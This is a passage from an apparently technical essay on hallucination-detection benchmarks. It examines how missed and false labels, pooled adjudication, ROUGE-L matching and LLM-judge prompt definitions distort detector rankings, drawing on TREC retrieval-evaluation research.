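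Many of these mistakes were faithful text labelled as hallucinated. In one example, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled as unsupported. In the summary dataset, only about 11% of texts were originally labelled as faithful. If the sample resembled the full dataset, those texts could account for at most about 11 of the 17 percentage points of error, so at least a third of the wrong labels must have marked faithful summaries as hallucinated.

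Correcting the labels changed the ranking of detectors. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, moving it from third to first of nine, while the smaller DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth. Part of this shift comes from the correction method. Researchers changed a label only if it conflicted with the combined judgment of four LLMs, including GPT-4, so every correction moved the labels closer to that judgment. DeBERTa-v3 had been trained on uncorrected labels from the same datasets and may have learned their mistakes. The corrected labels are more accurate, but GPT-4's gain is not a fair measure of how much the old labels understated its performance.

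Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, avoided part of this problem by not ranking the four LLMs that had helped to find suspect labels. They collected 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks and used LLMs to select 344 for human review. They judged 117 of these to be mislabelled and 159 to be ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled statements and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck, a small model built for checking statements against documents, fell from second place to fifth of nine.

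Ambiguous statements have no settled label, so they can't be counted as missed errors. In one case, the source supported the statement only if the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Someone who recounts errors in a benchmark has to label such statements one way or the other, and any they strictly label as unsupported will look like errors that the first annotators missed.

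Most of Seo and colleagues' corrections also removed hallucination labels. Their counts before and after the review imply that at least about 70 of the 117 corrections changed a statement from unsupported to supported. Among the 100 RAGTruth statements in their sample, the number labelled as supported was 50 both before and after the review, so there was no net increase in hallucinations. This fits poorly with the large increases in RAGTruth++ and RAGTruth-Enhance, but the sample is small, and Seo and colleagues had first filtered out statements that were too vague to verify.

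The annotators' task probably explains the difference in direction. Someone given one statement and one source must judge that statement, and can be wrong either way. Someone reading a long response must first notice which phrases need checking, and any phrase they overlook stays unmarked. Missed errors should therefore make up most of the mistakes when annotators search long responses, as in MDHJudgments, and a smaller share when they judge isolated claims.

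### Why readers miss errors

Most of a chatbot's answer is usually correct, and the wrong part may be a single phrase. In one section in MDHJudgments, a chatbot wrote that inflammation from Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can lead to greasy stools. This is true of Crohn's disease, but ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't usually have this effect. The annotators missed the error, but GPT-5 found it. A medical expert also missed it at first and changed their mind after reading GPT-5's comment. The claim sounds right because medical texts often mention the two diseases together.

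Longer answers give annotators more to check and also contain more errors. Among RAGTruth's question-answering responses, the shortest third averaged 0.21 marked hallucinations and the longest third averaged 0.87. In answers and summaries, the marked hallucinations tended to come towards the end. If annotators tire as they read, they will be least attentive where errors are most common.

Many errors are also impossible to spot without research. The medical experts said they would need to look something up in 12% of their first judgments, and the fact-checkers in 35%. An annotator who doesn't know whether a claim is true and has several more sections to read may not flag it. The MDHJudgments instructions may have encouraged this by telling annotators to expect many, if not most, sections to be accurate. That was reasonable advice about chatbot answers in general, but it could lead annotators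 to accept doubtful claims.

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that annotators miss hallucinations partly because they are asked to mark spans. People who mark spans can skim the text and highlight whatever stands out, without working out what a correct answer would be. The researchers instead asked 40 people to correct 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which earlier annotators had marked hallucinated spans. Four people rewrote each answer with help from Google or GPT-4o, and the researchers treated any deleted text as hallucinated.

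Rewriting produced more marked text than span marking did. With rewriting, each answer had 269 tokens (short pieces of text) that at least half the annotators marked, compared with 195 with span marking. The number of tokens that all annotators marked was 157 per answer with rewriting and 30 with span marking. Average agreement on a token was also higher with rewriting, at 0.76 compared with 0.46.

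The 38% improvement at the half-agreement threshold is probably the better guide to how much more the rewriters noticed. The gap under full agreement is much larger partly because up to six people marked each answer in Mu-SHROOM, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than four. The rewriters also had better search tools, since the original annotators could use only Wikipedia.

People correcting a text also delete material that isn't false. One answer named the wrong film as a director's debut and added that the film had won the top prize at Cannes. The named film did win it, but the person correcting the answer deleted the sentence because it no longer fit the corrected answer. The experiment suggests that making people correct a text helps them find errors, but it doesn't show how much of the extra deleted text was hallucinated.

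### High agreement between annotators who miss the same errors

When errors are rare, annotators can agree on nearly everything and still miss most of the errors, yet benchmark builders often report agreement as evidence that their labels are good. Suppose two people read the 1,000 sections from the earlier example, and each finds a random fifth of the 100 errors. On average, both mark 4 errors, only one of them marks another 32, and neither marks the other 64. They disagree on 32 sections, so their agreement is 96.8%, even though together they missed almost two-thirds of the errors.

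Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In this example, it would be about 0.18. The pattern is similar in MDHJudgments, where pairs of first-pass annotators agreed in 85% of their comparisons but had an alpha of only 0.15. Nearly all of their agreements were that a section had no error. When at least one annotator in a pair reported an error, both did only 13% of the time.

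So a low alpha is a useful warning, but labels can be incomplete even when alpha is high. If the two readers in the example had found the same 20 obvious errors and missed the same 80 subtle ones, their agreement would be 100% and alpha would be 1.

RAGTruth's annotators seem to have often missed hallucinations in the same responses. They disagreed on 8.2% of responses. If that rate refers to whether a response contained any hallucination and also holds for RAGTruth-Enhance, they disagreed on about 220 of its 2,675 responses. Yu and colleagues found hallucinations in 676 responses that the original labels recorded as clean. Even if every disagreement was among those 676, both original annotators would have marked more than 450 of them, about two-thirds, as clean. A third review that starts only when the first two annotators disagree would not have covered these responses.

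## Why pooled labels disadvantage new detectors

In the running example, suppose human judges review a pool of every section flagged by the annotators, detector A or detector B, and judge each one correctly. They read about 88 sections instead of 1,000. The annotators had marked 20 errors. B added none to these, but A added 56. The reference labels now contain 76 of the 100 errors, so c rises from 0.2 to 0.76.

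A developer then tests a new detector, C, on these labels. C is as good as A, flagging 70 sections with a real error and 10 clean ones, but it finds a different set of errors. Of those 70 sections, 53 are marked as errors in the reference. No judge reviewed the other 17, so they are treated as clean, and C's correct flags on them count as false alarms.

| | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
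|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70/80 = 87.5% | 70/76 = 92% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| B | 18/20 = 90% | 18/76 = 24% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| C | 53/80 = 66% | 53/76 = 70% | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The gap between A and C has two causes. C loses precision because nobody judged 17 of the real errors it flagged, whereas judges confirmed all of A's. A's measured recall is also too high, because 24 of the 30 errors it missed are outside the pool and don't count against it. C's measured recall is about right, because the errors it found overlap with the pool no more than chance would predict.

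Even a perfect new detector would rank below A. It would flag all 100 errors and nothing else, but 24 of those flags would count as false alarms, giving it an F1 of 0.86.

The size of the penalty depends on which errors a detector finds, as well as how many. A detector that finds 70 real errors and raises 10 false alarms could score from 0.59, if those 70 include all 24 errors outside the pool, to 0.90, if they include none of them.

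Pooling still made the labels much better. A and C would both have scored about 0.28 against the annotators' marks alone, far behind B. The pooled labels correctly put both ahead of B, but they show a difference between A and C that doesn't exist.

### When the bias is small

Retrieval researchers measure pool bias by rescoring a system as if it had never contributed to the pool. In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) took each run in a TREC pool (one system's ranked results for every topic), removed the relevant documents that only that run had contributed, and scored the run again. Buckley and colleagues call this the "leave out uniques" test and report that Zobel's scores changed by an average of 0.5% on one TREC collection and 2.2% on another. They prefer a stricter version that removes the relevant documents that only one research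 group found, because groups often submit several variants of the same system. On the TREC-8 collection, from 1999, the stricter test changed scores by an average of 0.8%. Using different relevance judges or topics can change scores by about as much, so researchers treated differences of this size as noise.

Despite these small changes, Zobel concluded that many relevant documents were probably still missing from the pools and that recall was overestimated, but that comparisons between systems were reliable. According to a TREC slide on his study, the additional relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, which helps to explain why the comparisons were reliable. This means that k, the share of a system's real finds that the labels include, was about the same for every system.

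Removing a system from an old pool only simulates a new one. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested new systems more directly, using TREC-8. Its pools came from the top 100 documents of 71 runs, with 86,830 relevance judgments across 50 topics. They ran two versions of a standard keyword method and three neural retrieval models, which use learned representations of text and didn't exist when TREC-8 took place in 1999. They pooled the top 50 documents from these five runs and from 52 old runs that had never contributed to the original pools, then had people judge the 3,842 previously unjudged documents.

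Only 158 of these documents (4%) were relevant. Voorhees and colleagues then ranked all 134 runs with the old and the expanded judgments. When they ranked by mean average precision (MAP), Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.993, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Average precision is the mean, for one topic, of the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counting zero for any the system missed, and MAP is its mean over all topics. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents across the 50 topics, too few to change its position much.

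Individual topics were less stable. On one topic with 28 known relevant documents, the judges found four more. A neural run then rose 53 places, although its average precision increased only from 0.002 to 0.019. A benchmark with few items could show similar jumps because it averages over fewer topics or texts.

The models tested also limit the result. The three neural runs ranked between 51st and 96th on the expanded judgments, partly because the researchers had trained the models on a different collection. Better-adapted models might have found more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues think TREC-8 is unlikely to seriously underrate a system, since that system would have to find many new relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones.

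The TREC-8 pools were unusually complete partly because thirteen of the submitted runs were manual, meaning that a person had intervened, for example by rewriting queries or checking results. The manual runs contributed 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic run had added to the pools, almost a quarter of all the relevant documents. When Voorhees and colleagues removed these documents and built new pools from the neural runs and other automatic ones, they recovered fewer than 100 of them.

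Yet losing about 1,000 relevant documents hardly affected the ranking, with a tau of 0.98 for MAP. Most of the automatic runs hadn't retrieved those documents anyway, and the manual runs were good enough to stay ahead without them. Missing labels bias a comparison only if some systems find the missing items more often than others. In the running example, the 24 errors outside the pool matter so much because C finds 17 of them and A finds none.

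### When the bias is large

Small pools built from one kind of system can produce much worse rankings. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) used data from a 2019 TREC track in which 27 of the 38 document-retrieval runs were neural and 11 were traditional. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues built pools from the top ten documents of about half the traditional runs, keeping each group's runs together, and scored all the other runs on the resulting labels. They repeated this with ten random splits and compared the rankings with those from the track's full pools.

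For neural runs, the average tau was 0.68 under nDCG@10, a score for the top ten results that gives more weight to higher ranks. Under mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the position of the first relevant document, it was −0.12, no better than a random order. A single unjudged document at the top of a list can greatly change a system's reciprocal rank. Pools built from half the neural runs gave higher taus for the remaining neural runs, 0.84 under nDCG@10 and 0.64 under mean reciprocal rank.

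Part of this difference probably comes from the number of contributing runs, since half the traditional runs is five or six and half the neural runs is 13 or 14. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that more numerous and varied runs might have made the traditional pools more reliable. The neural pools were also at least as good as the traditional pools for ranking traditional runs, so a pool made from the same kind of system is not always the best one, and the number of relevant items it contains also matters.

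Deep pools from varied systems can fail too if the collection is large enough. In 2005, TREC built a collection called AQUAINT from about a million news articles and pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. NIST expected these pools to be good because the runs were more varied than usual, many involved human interaction, and experiments with older collections suggested that a depth of about 50 was enough.

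However, one run, sab05ror1, would have scored almost a quarter lower if the labels had left out the relevant documents that only it contributed. The topics came from earlier TREC collections, so relevance judgments for them already existed. Sabir Research built the run's queries from up to 250 words that were common in the documents already judged relevant to each topic, instead of relying on the topic's own words. The run contributed 2,750 documents to the pools, including about 405 relevant ones that no other run contributed. With those relevant documents in the labels, its MAP was 0.266, slightly above the median. Without them, it would have been 0.202. The next largest loss from leaving out a run's unique documents was 12%, and the average for the collection was 3.2%.

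Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the words in the topic titles. Most search systems rank documents containing those words first. In a larger collection, more documents contain them, and these documents can fill the pool before other relevant ones get in. The researchers measured how often title words appeared in the relevant documents for the same 50 topics in AQUAINT and in an older collection half its size. The average share was 0.72 in AQUAINT and 0.59 in the older collection, but only 0.53 in the documents that sab05ror1 alone had found. The researchers concluded that how deep a pool must be depends on the size of the collection.

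A high proportion of relevant documents in the pool is also a warning sign that the pool is incomplete. In TREC-8, 5.4% of the judged documents were relevant, compared with 17.4% in AQUAINT and 23% in a 2005 collection of 25 million web pages. If judges still find many relevant documents at the bottom of a pool, there are probably more below it. The same reasoning applies to hallucination pools, although the percentages aren't comparable, because a detector contributes only the passages it flags, while a TREC run contributes a fixed number of documents. If judges confirm most of the errors flagged by each new detector, the pool is far from complete.

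Buckley and colleagues also point out that pool bias can only lower the score of the run it affects. A new system that beats the old ones despite the bias is therefore probably better, while one that loses may or may not be worse. The same reasoning applies to detectors if precision and recall are considered separately. If the judges' decisions are right and C had beaten A on both measures, C would truly be better on both. A win on F1 is slightly weaker evidence, because incomplete labels favour cautious detectors.

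### A leave-one-out test for detectors

A benchmark's builders can run the same kind of test on hallucination detectors without paying for new judgments if they recorded which detectors flagged each item.

1. For every item in the pool, list the detectors and annotators that flagged it.
2. Score and rank all detectors on the full reference labels.
3. Choose one detector and relabel as clean every confirmed error that only this detector flagged.
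4. Score all detectors again. Record how much the omitted detector's score fell and which pairs of detectors changed places.
5. Restore the labels and repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other detectors.
6. Repeat the test for whole families, such as all detectors built on the same language model, removing every confirmed error that only members of the family flagged.

Suppose the judges in the example now review C's flags too. They confirm the 17 extra errors it found, and the reference grows to 93 errors. A and C both score 0.81, which is right because they are equally good. To test A as a new detector, we remove the 17 errors that only A found. The reference shrinks to 76, and A's score falls to 0.68, the same score C had before the judges reviewed its flags.

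A's disadvantage is larger than the 0.13 drop in its own score, because C's score also rises from 0.81 to 0.90 when the reference no longer includes 17 errors that C missed. This leaves a gap of 0.22 between two equally good detectors, so step 4 rescores every detector, including those that stay in the pool.

An average can also hide a large loss for one detector. B has no unique finds, so omitting it changes nothing, and the average loss for the three detectors is only about 0.09. The largest loss is more useful to someone with an unusual detector, as sab05ror1 showed in a collection with an average loss of 3.2%.

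The results will be noisy when a detector has few unique finds. Resampling the benchmark's responses and repeating the test would show whether a change in rank is larger than expected by chance.

### Similar detectors hide the bias

If two detectors find nearly the same errors, removing one from the pool has little effect on its score, because the other still supplies most of the errors it found. Suppose the pool contains the annotators' marks and the flags of A, B and A2, a version of A with a slightly different prompt. Like A, A2 finds 70 errors. A also found 67 of them, and the other three are new to the pool. The reference then holds 79 errors, and A scores 0.88. If the annotators and B missed the three errors that A found and A2 missed, omitting A removes only those three from the reference, and A's score falls to 0.86.

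A loss of 0.02 understates the bias against new detectors, because it comes from omitting only one of two similar detectors. C would find about 55 of the 79 errors but score only 0.69. If judges reviewed its flags too, its score would rise to about 0.80, so the current labels lower it by about 0.11. Omitting A and A2 together does reveal the bias, because the reference shrinks to the annotators' original 20 errors and A's score falls to 0.28. But this loss of 0.60 is too large as an estimate for C. Omitting a whole family can overstate the bias because it removes almost everything the detectors added to the pool, leaving a much poorer set of labels than the one the benchmark uses.

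Buckley and colleagues suspected that this had happened with the 2005 web collection. The average loss was only 3.9%, even when they left out all of a group's runs at once. But TREC had required groups to submit a run that used only the topic title as its query, and most of the runs in the pools also emphasized title words. Those runs would all have missed relevant documents without title words, so removing any one group's runs couldn't reveal the gap. AQUAINT probably had the same kind of gap, but one unusual run exposed it there.

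A hallucination pool built entirely from LLM judges could have a similar blind spot. If all the judges label a widely repeated medical myth as true, omitting any or all of them won't reveal the error. Voorhees and colleagues state the general rule that any problem such a test finds is real, but the test can miss problems that exist.

*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) ran the test by family on 11 retrieval systems. Ten of them used five language-embedding models, each alone and combined with keyword search, and the eleventh used keyword search by itself. The researchers pooled the top 100 documents from each system, had GPT-4.1 judge them all, and then treated the documents that only one family had retrieved as not relevant.

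The effect varied widely between datasets. On TREC-COVID, a collection of biomedical articles, ten pairs of systems changed places and the largest loss in nDCG@10 was 0.055. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, eight pairs did, and the largest loss was 0.033. A second financial dataset had one swap. Natural Questions, a set of general questions, had none, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to greater overlap between what the families retrieved. The same systems can produce a fair pool for one dataset and an unfair one for another, so a benchmark builder can't rely on a test run on different texts. Because GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, the experiment measures how much the unique documents affected rankings based on its labels, but not how far those rankings were from human ones.

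### Repeat runs on medical answers

MDHJudgments, Cecil and Freedman's medical dataset, provides more direct evidence for detectors, because only one run of GPT-5 contributed to its pool. Cecil and Freedman later ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt and settings, and ran Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times with the same prompt. None of these 18 runs contributed to the pool. The table compares the original run with the median of each set of new runs.

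| | Precision, expert labels | Recall, expert labels | Precision, fact-checker labels | Recall, fact-checker labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contributing run | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 82% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs | 83% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

Whether a GPT-5 run contributed to the pool also affects how it compares with human annotators. The first-pass annotators had a precision of 87% on the expert labels. The original run, which contributed to the pool, appears more precise than the annotators, while the new runs appear less precise.

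Nobody judged the flags that the new runs placed on sections outside the pool, so we can't tell which are real errors. For every 100 errors in the expert labels, a typical new GPT-5 run made about 82 flags, of which 67 matched an error and 15 didn't. Some of those 15 probably repeat flags that the experts already rejected. If about seven of the 15 were real errors, the new runs would be as precise as the original run. That is plausible, since the experts confirmed about nine in ten of the original run's flags.

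Comparing runs of the same model gives a stronger reason to suspect pool bias. All ten GPT-5 runs used the same configuration, so there is no reason to expect the original to be much better than the others. On the expert labels, the nine new runs had precisions between 81% and 83% and recalls between 66% and 69%. The original was above both ranges, and above the corresponding ranges for the fact-checkers' labels. Chance could explain a point or two, but probably not an eight-point gap in precision. Most of that gap is likely due to the original run having contributed to the pool, unless GPT-5 changed between the runs.

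This comparison isn't possible for Gemini, because no Gemini run had all its flags judged. Gemini's recall was eight or nine points below that of the new GPT-5 runs. It may be worse at finding errors, or it may find errors that GPT-5 and the annotators missed. Cecil and Freedman note that GPT-5's higher recall could come from the similarity of its runs rather than a real advantage over Gemini. But Gemini's precision was about the same as that of the new GPT-5 runs, so there is no sign that its flags fell outside the reference more often.

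The new GPT-5 runs are also close relatives of the original, like A and A2, so the eight-point gap may understate the penalty for a detector that works very differently. A rough leave-one-out test shows how much the original run's precision depended on its own flags. GPT-5 had flagged 592 of the 834 sections in the pool, and annotators had reported no error in 389 of those 592. Without GPT-5's flags, most of those 389 sections would have stayed out of the pool and counted as clean, and its precision would have been at most about 34%. The limit could be somewhat higher, because the researchers also sent some sections to the adjudicators when an error they had tried to plant went unreported. The pool had only one LLM run, so omitting it removes a whole family of detectors, and 34% is closer to the worst case for a new detector than to Gemini's situation.

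## Labels made by comparing answers with a short reference

Most question-answering benchmarks have no adjudicators. Their labels come from comparing each response with a short list of accepted answers, which the detectors never see. Like a pool, this list is incomplete, and an answer that doesn't match it counts as a hallucination. The labeling errors therefore tend to be correct answers marked as hallucinations, the opposite of what happens when annotators overlook errors and mark hallucinations as clean.

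A list of accepted answers can't include every correct response. Li and colleagues' instructions for OpenHalDet's LLM judge include a sample question about the richest person who didn't finish high school, with "Amancio Ortega" and "I have no comment" as the accepted answers. The response "the founder of Zara" refers to Ortega but shares no words with his name. If someone else takes Ortega's place, the list won't include the correct answer. The list also can't be used to check details that a response adds, such as where Ortega was born.

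### Word overlap and long answers

ROUGE-L, the most common comparison rule, penalises long answers even when they contain the accepted answer word for word. Suppose the reference has n words, the response has m words, and the longest sequence of words they share in the same order has s words. Precision is s/m, recall is s/n, and the ROUGE-L score is their harmonic mean, 2s/(m + n).

Suppose the question is when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the only accepted answer is "2019". The response "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" has nine words and shares one with the reference, so it scores 2/10, or 0.2. Researchers who count an answer as correct only above 0.3 would label this response a hallucination. Even a response that contains the whole reference falls below 0.3 if it is more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference, and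 below 0.5 if it is more than three times as long.

The rule can also label wrong answers as correct. If the reference were "It was approved in 2019", the response "It was approved in 2018" would share four of its five words and score 0.8.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Progress* that responses of more than 100 tokens from Mistral-7B, a small open model, consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. This is because, under the formula, a 100-word response can't reach 0.3 unless the reference has at least 18 words.

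Lowering the threshold instead lets more hallucinations pass as correct. Valjakka and colleagues chose the ROUGE-L thresholds that best matched human labels, which were between 0.03 and 0.07 for most answers. At 0.03, a 60-word response is labeled correct if it shares a single word with a three-word reference, even if that word is "the". These thresholds wrongly flagged only 13% of the correct answers but missed 49% of the hallucinations.

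Metrics that compare meanings don't necessarily do better than those that compare exact words. One such metric, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words in the two texts. Janiak and colleagues tested ROUGE, which compares exact words, and several meaning-based metrics against labels from an LLM judge. For both models they used, ROUGE was better than BERTScore at separating answers the judge labeled correct from those it labeled incorrect.

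### One set of answers under two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues built a human-labelled dataset to test how much the labels depend on the definition of a hallucination. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered each question, which gave 900 answers.

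One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, comparing each with the reference and searching the web when the reference wasn't enough. True details missing from the reference didn't count as errors. A second annotator independently labelled 300 answers, and the two agreed on 271. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.808. The main results use only the labels from the first annotator, who marked 401 answers as hallucinations and 499 as correct.

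The researchers then had seven LLM judges label the same answers with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The correctness prompt limited hallucinations to contradictions and specific false details, and specified that a detail missing from the reference is not a contradiction.

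They also tested strict entailment, in which a smaller model estimates the probability that the answer follows logically from the reference. If the probability is below 0.5, the answer is labeled a hallucination. The table gives the total results for all three answering models.

| Source of labels | Correct answers labelled as hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations labelled as correct (of 401) |
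|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) |
| ROUGE-L, tuned thresholds | 63 (13%) | 195 (49%) |
| Strict entailment | 468 (94%) | 6 (1%) |

The most extreme case for GPT-5.4 was the set of 300 Mistral answers. With the faithfulness prompt, the model labelled 144 of the 147 correct answers as hallucinations and missed no actual hallucinations. With the correctness prompt, it made 40 false positives and missed 17 hallucinations. Changing the prompt had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which went from 28 false positives and 18 misses to 24 false positives and 20 misses on the same answers.

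Most of GPT-5.4's 144 "errors" probably followed the instructions, because its first prompt defined a true detail missing from a one-line reference as a hallucination. Claude seems to have applied the same definition more loosely, although Valjakka and colleagues didn't investigate why. A judge's accuracy under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to its ability. A comparison using only the faithfulness prompt would make GPT-5.4 look like a poor fact-checker, but with the correctness prompt the two models made 123 and 112 mistakes out of 900.

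The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which could have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each definition. With the short prompts, changing the definition from faithfulness to correctness cut false positives from 266 to 60. Adding a decision tree to the faithfulness definition raised false positives from 266 to 317. The definition therefore explains nearly all of the improvement.

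Correctness is harder to judge than faithfulness. A judge can check faithfulness by comparing two texts, but deciding whether an added detail is true requires knowledge that the reference may not contain. GPT-5.4 missed 47 hallucinations with the correctness prompt, compared with 4 before. Llama-3-8B did much worse, missing 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations with the same prompt, even though it had passed all six simple test cases of that prompt's rule. Its errors may come from a lack of factual knowledge rather than a misreading of the rule.

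The better judges came fairly close to human agreement. The second annotator differed from the first on 9.7% of the answers they both labelled, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 differed from the first on 13.7% and 12.4% of all 900 answers. Some of those differences may come from the annotator's mistakes. Disagreement was much more common on longer answers. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers with at most 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers with at least 96. A benchmark builder who validates a judge on one-line answers could therefore greatly overestimate how well it labels paragraphs.

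### What false hallucination labels do to detector scores

Errors that the labels miss make a good detector's precision look too low. Correct answers mislabeled as hallucinations make its recall look too low, because each one it rightly leaves unflagged counts as a missed hallucination.

GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels mark 297 of the 300 Mistral answers as hallucinations. A perfect detector would flag only the 153 real ones. Scored against GPT-5.4's labels, it would have 100% precision but only 52% recall, for an F1 of 0.68, while a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.995. Scored against the human labels, the perfect detector would have an F1 of 1 and the detector that flagged everything would have 0.68, so the faulty labels almost exactly reverse their scores.

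Wrong labels also lower AUROC. If the errors were random within each class, then by the formula of Menon and colleagues, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score about 0.69 on GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels for all 900 answers and about 0.79 on its correctness labels. So even a judge that agrees with people fairly well can lower a good detector's AUROC by about 0.1.

Wrong labels are more common for answers that contain more information than the reference, which favours any detector that gives high scores to long answers.

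### Removing the extra details

Valjakka and colleagues tested directly whether the additional details were the cause. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled as correct and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to the part that answered the question. It could delete words but not add, change or reorder them. For example, one model had answered that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The shortened version left out the detail about Victoria.

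Human auditors confirmed that 138 of the shortened answers kept the core answer. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. Using the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini labelled 52.9% of the original answers as hallucinations, but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Removing the details turned 45 false positives into correct labels and created 4 new false positives.

This is good evidence that extra details cause at least half of the false positives, because each answer was compared with a shortened version of itself. The judge still labelled 28 of the shortened answers as hallucinations, and the cause of these errors is less clear. The auditors checked only that the answer was still there, not that every extra detail was gone, so some of the shortened answers may still have said more than the reference. In other cases, the judge may have failed to recognize the same answer in different words.

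### Rescoring detectors with an LLM judge

Janiak and colleagues measured how the choice of labels changes the ranking of real detectors. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets, then labelled every answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answer was correct.

They compared six detectors, none of which needs labelled training data. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. LN-entropy also uses several samples but measures the uncertainty of their wording, adjusted for length. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure patterns in the model's internal activations. The table gives their AUROCs for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set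 of real Google queries, when the prompt contained no example answers.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 (1st) | 0.678 (2nd) |
| EigenScore | 0.873 (2nd) | 0.669 (3rd) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (3rd) | 0.584 (5th) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (4th) | 0.729 (1st) |
| LN-entropy | 0.718 (5th) | 0.645 (4th) |
| LogDet | 0.628 (6th) | 0.508 (6th) |

Every score fell, and semantic entropy rose from fourth place to first. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but they divided the difference by the new score. The drop is about 31% of the original score. Both percentages understate the change because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity was 0.352 above guessing with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.084 above it with the judge's labels, so it lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage.

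These are among the largest changes in the study. Some scores rose with Llama's answers, including perplexity on TriviaQA, from 0.733 to 0.789, and LN-entropy on all three datasets. The ranking of detectors changed for Llama as well, with eRank falling from first to fourth on average and semantic entropy rising from third to first. ROUGE-L labels therefore don't inflate every detector's score, but they are unreliable for choosing between detectors.

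Giving the models five example answers in the prompt narrowed the gap. For Llama without examples, eRank's average AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.638 when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's. With the examples, it fell only from 0.707 to 0.678. The examples probably made the responses resemble the references more closely, which makes word overlap a better test. They helped less with Mistral, where perplexity's AUROC still fell from 0.806 to 0.645.

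To find out which labels were more accurate, three people independently assessed 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The judge and ROUGE-L each caught 95.7% of the hallucinations that the people found, but the judge's precision was 73.6% and ROUGE-L's was 40.1%. These figures imply that the sample had 70 hallucinations and 130 correct answers, and that ROUGE-L wrongly labelled 100 of the correct answers as hallucinations, while the judge mislabelled 24. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which is the opposite of these results.

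The check supports preferring the judge, but its figures don't describe Mistral's answers in general because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two sources conflicted. The counts imply between 76 and 130 conflicts among the 200 answers. An ordinary sample would probably contain fewer, and ROUGE-L's precision would then be higher than 40%.

Some of the judge's labels are also wrong. If the judge mislabelled about 24 of every 130 correct answers across the whole dataset, the AUROCs in the right-hand column are distorted too, and a detector that makes the same mistakes as the judge would score higher than it should.

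### Answer length as a detector

Some of the detectors whose measured performance fell most when the labels changed had been tracking answer length. Across the two models, EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 and 0.89, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Since ROUGE-L labels long answers as hallucinations almost automatically, a detector that responds to length will agree with its labels even if it cannot recognise errors.

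Janiak and colleagues showed this by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no new claims, but it lowers the ROUGE-L score of a correct answer. On NQ-Open, the AUROC on ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.935 with one repetition and 0.964 with four.

They then used length as a detector, this time with the LLM judge's labels and five examples in the prompt. For Mistral, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 over the three datasets. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. For Llama, the best length measure was the variation in length among the sampled answers, which scored 0.751, behind perplexity, semantic entropy and LN-entropy but slightly ahead of EigenScore.

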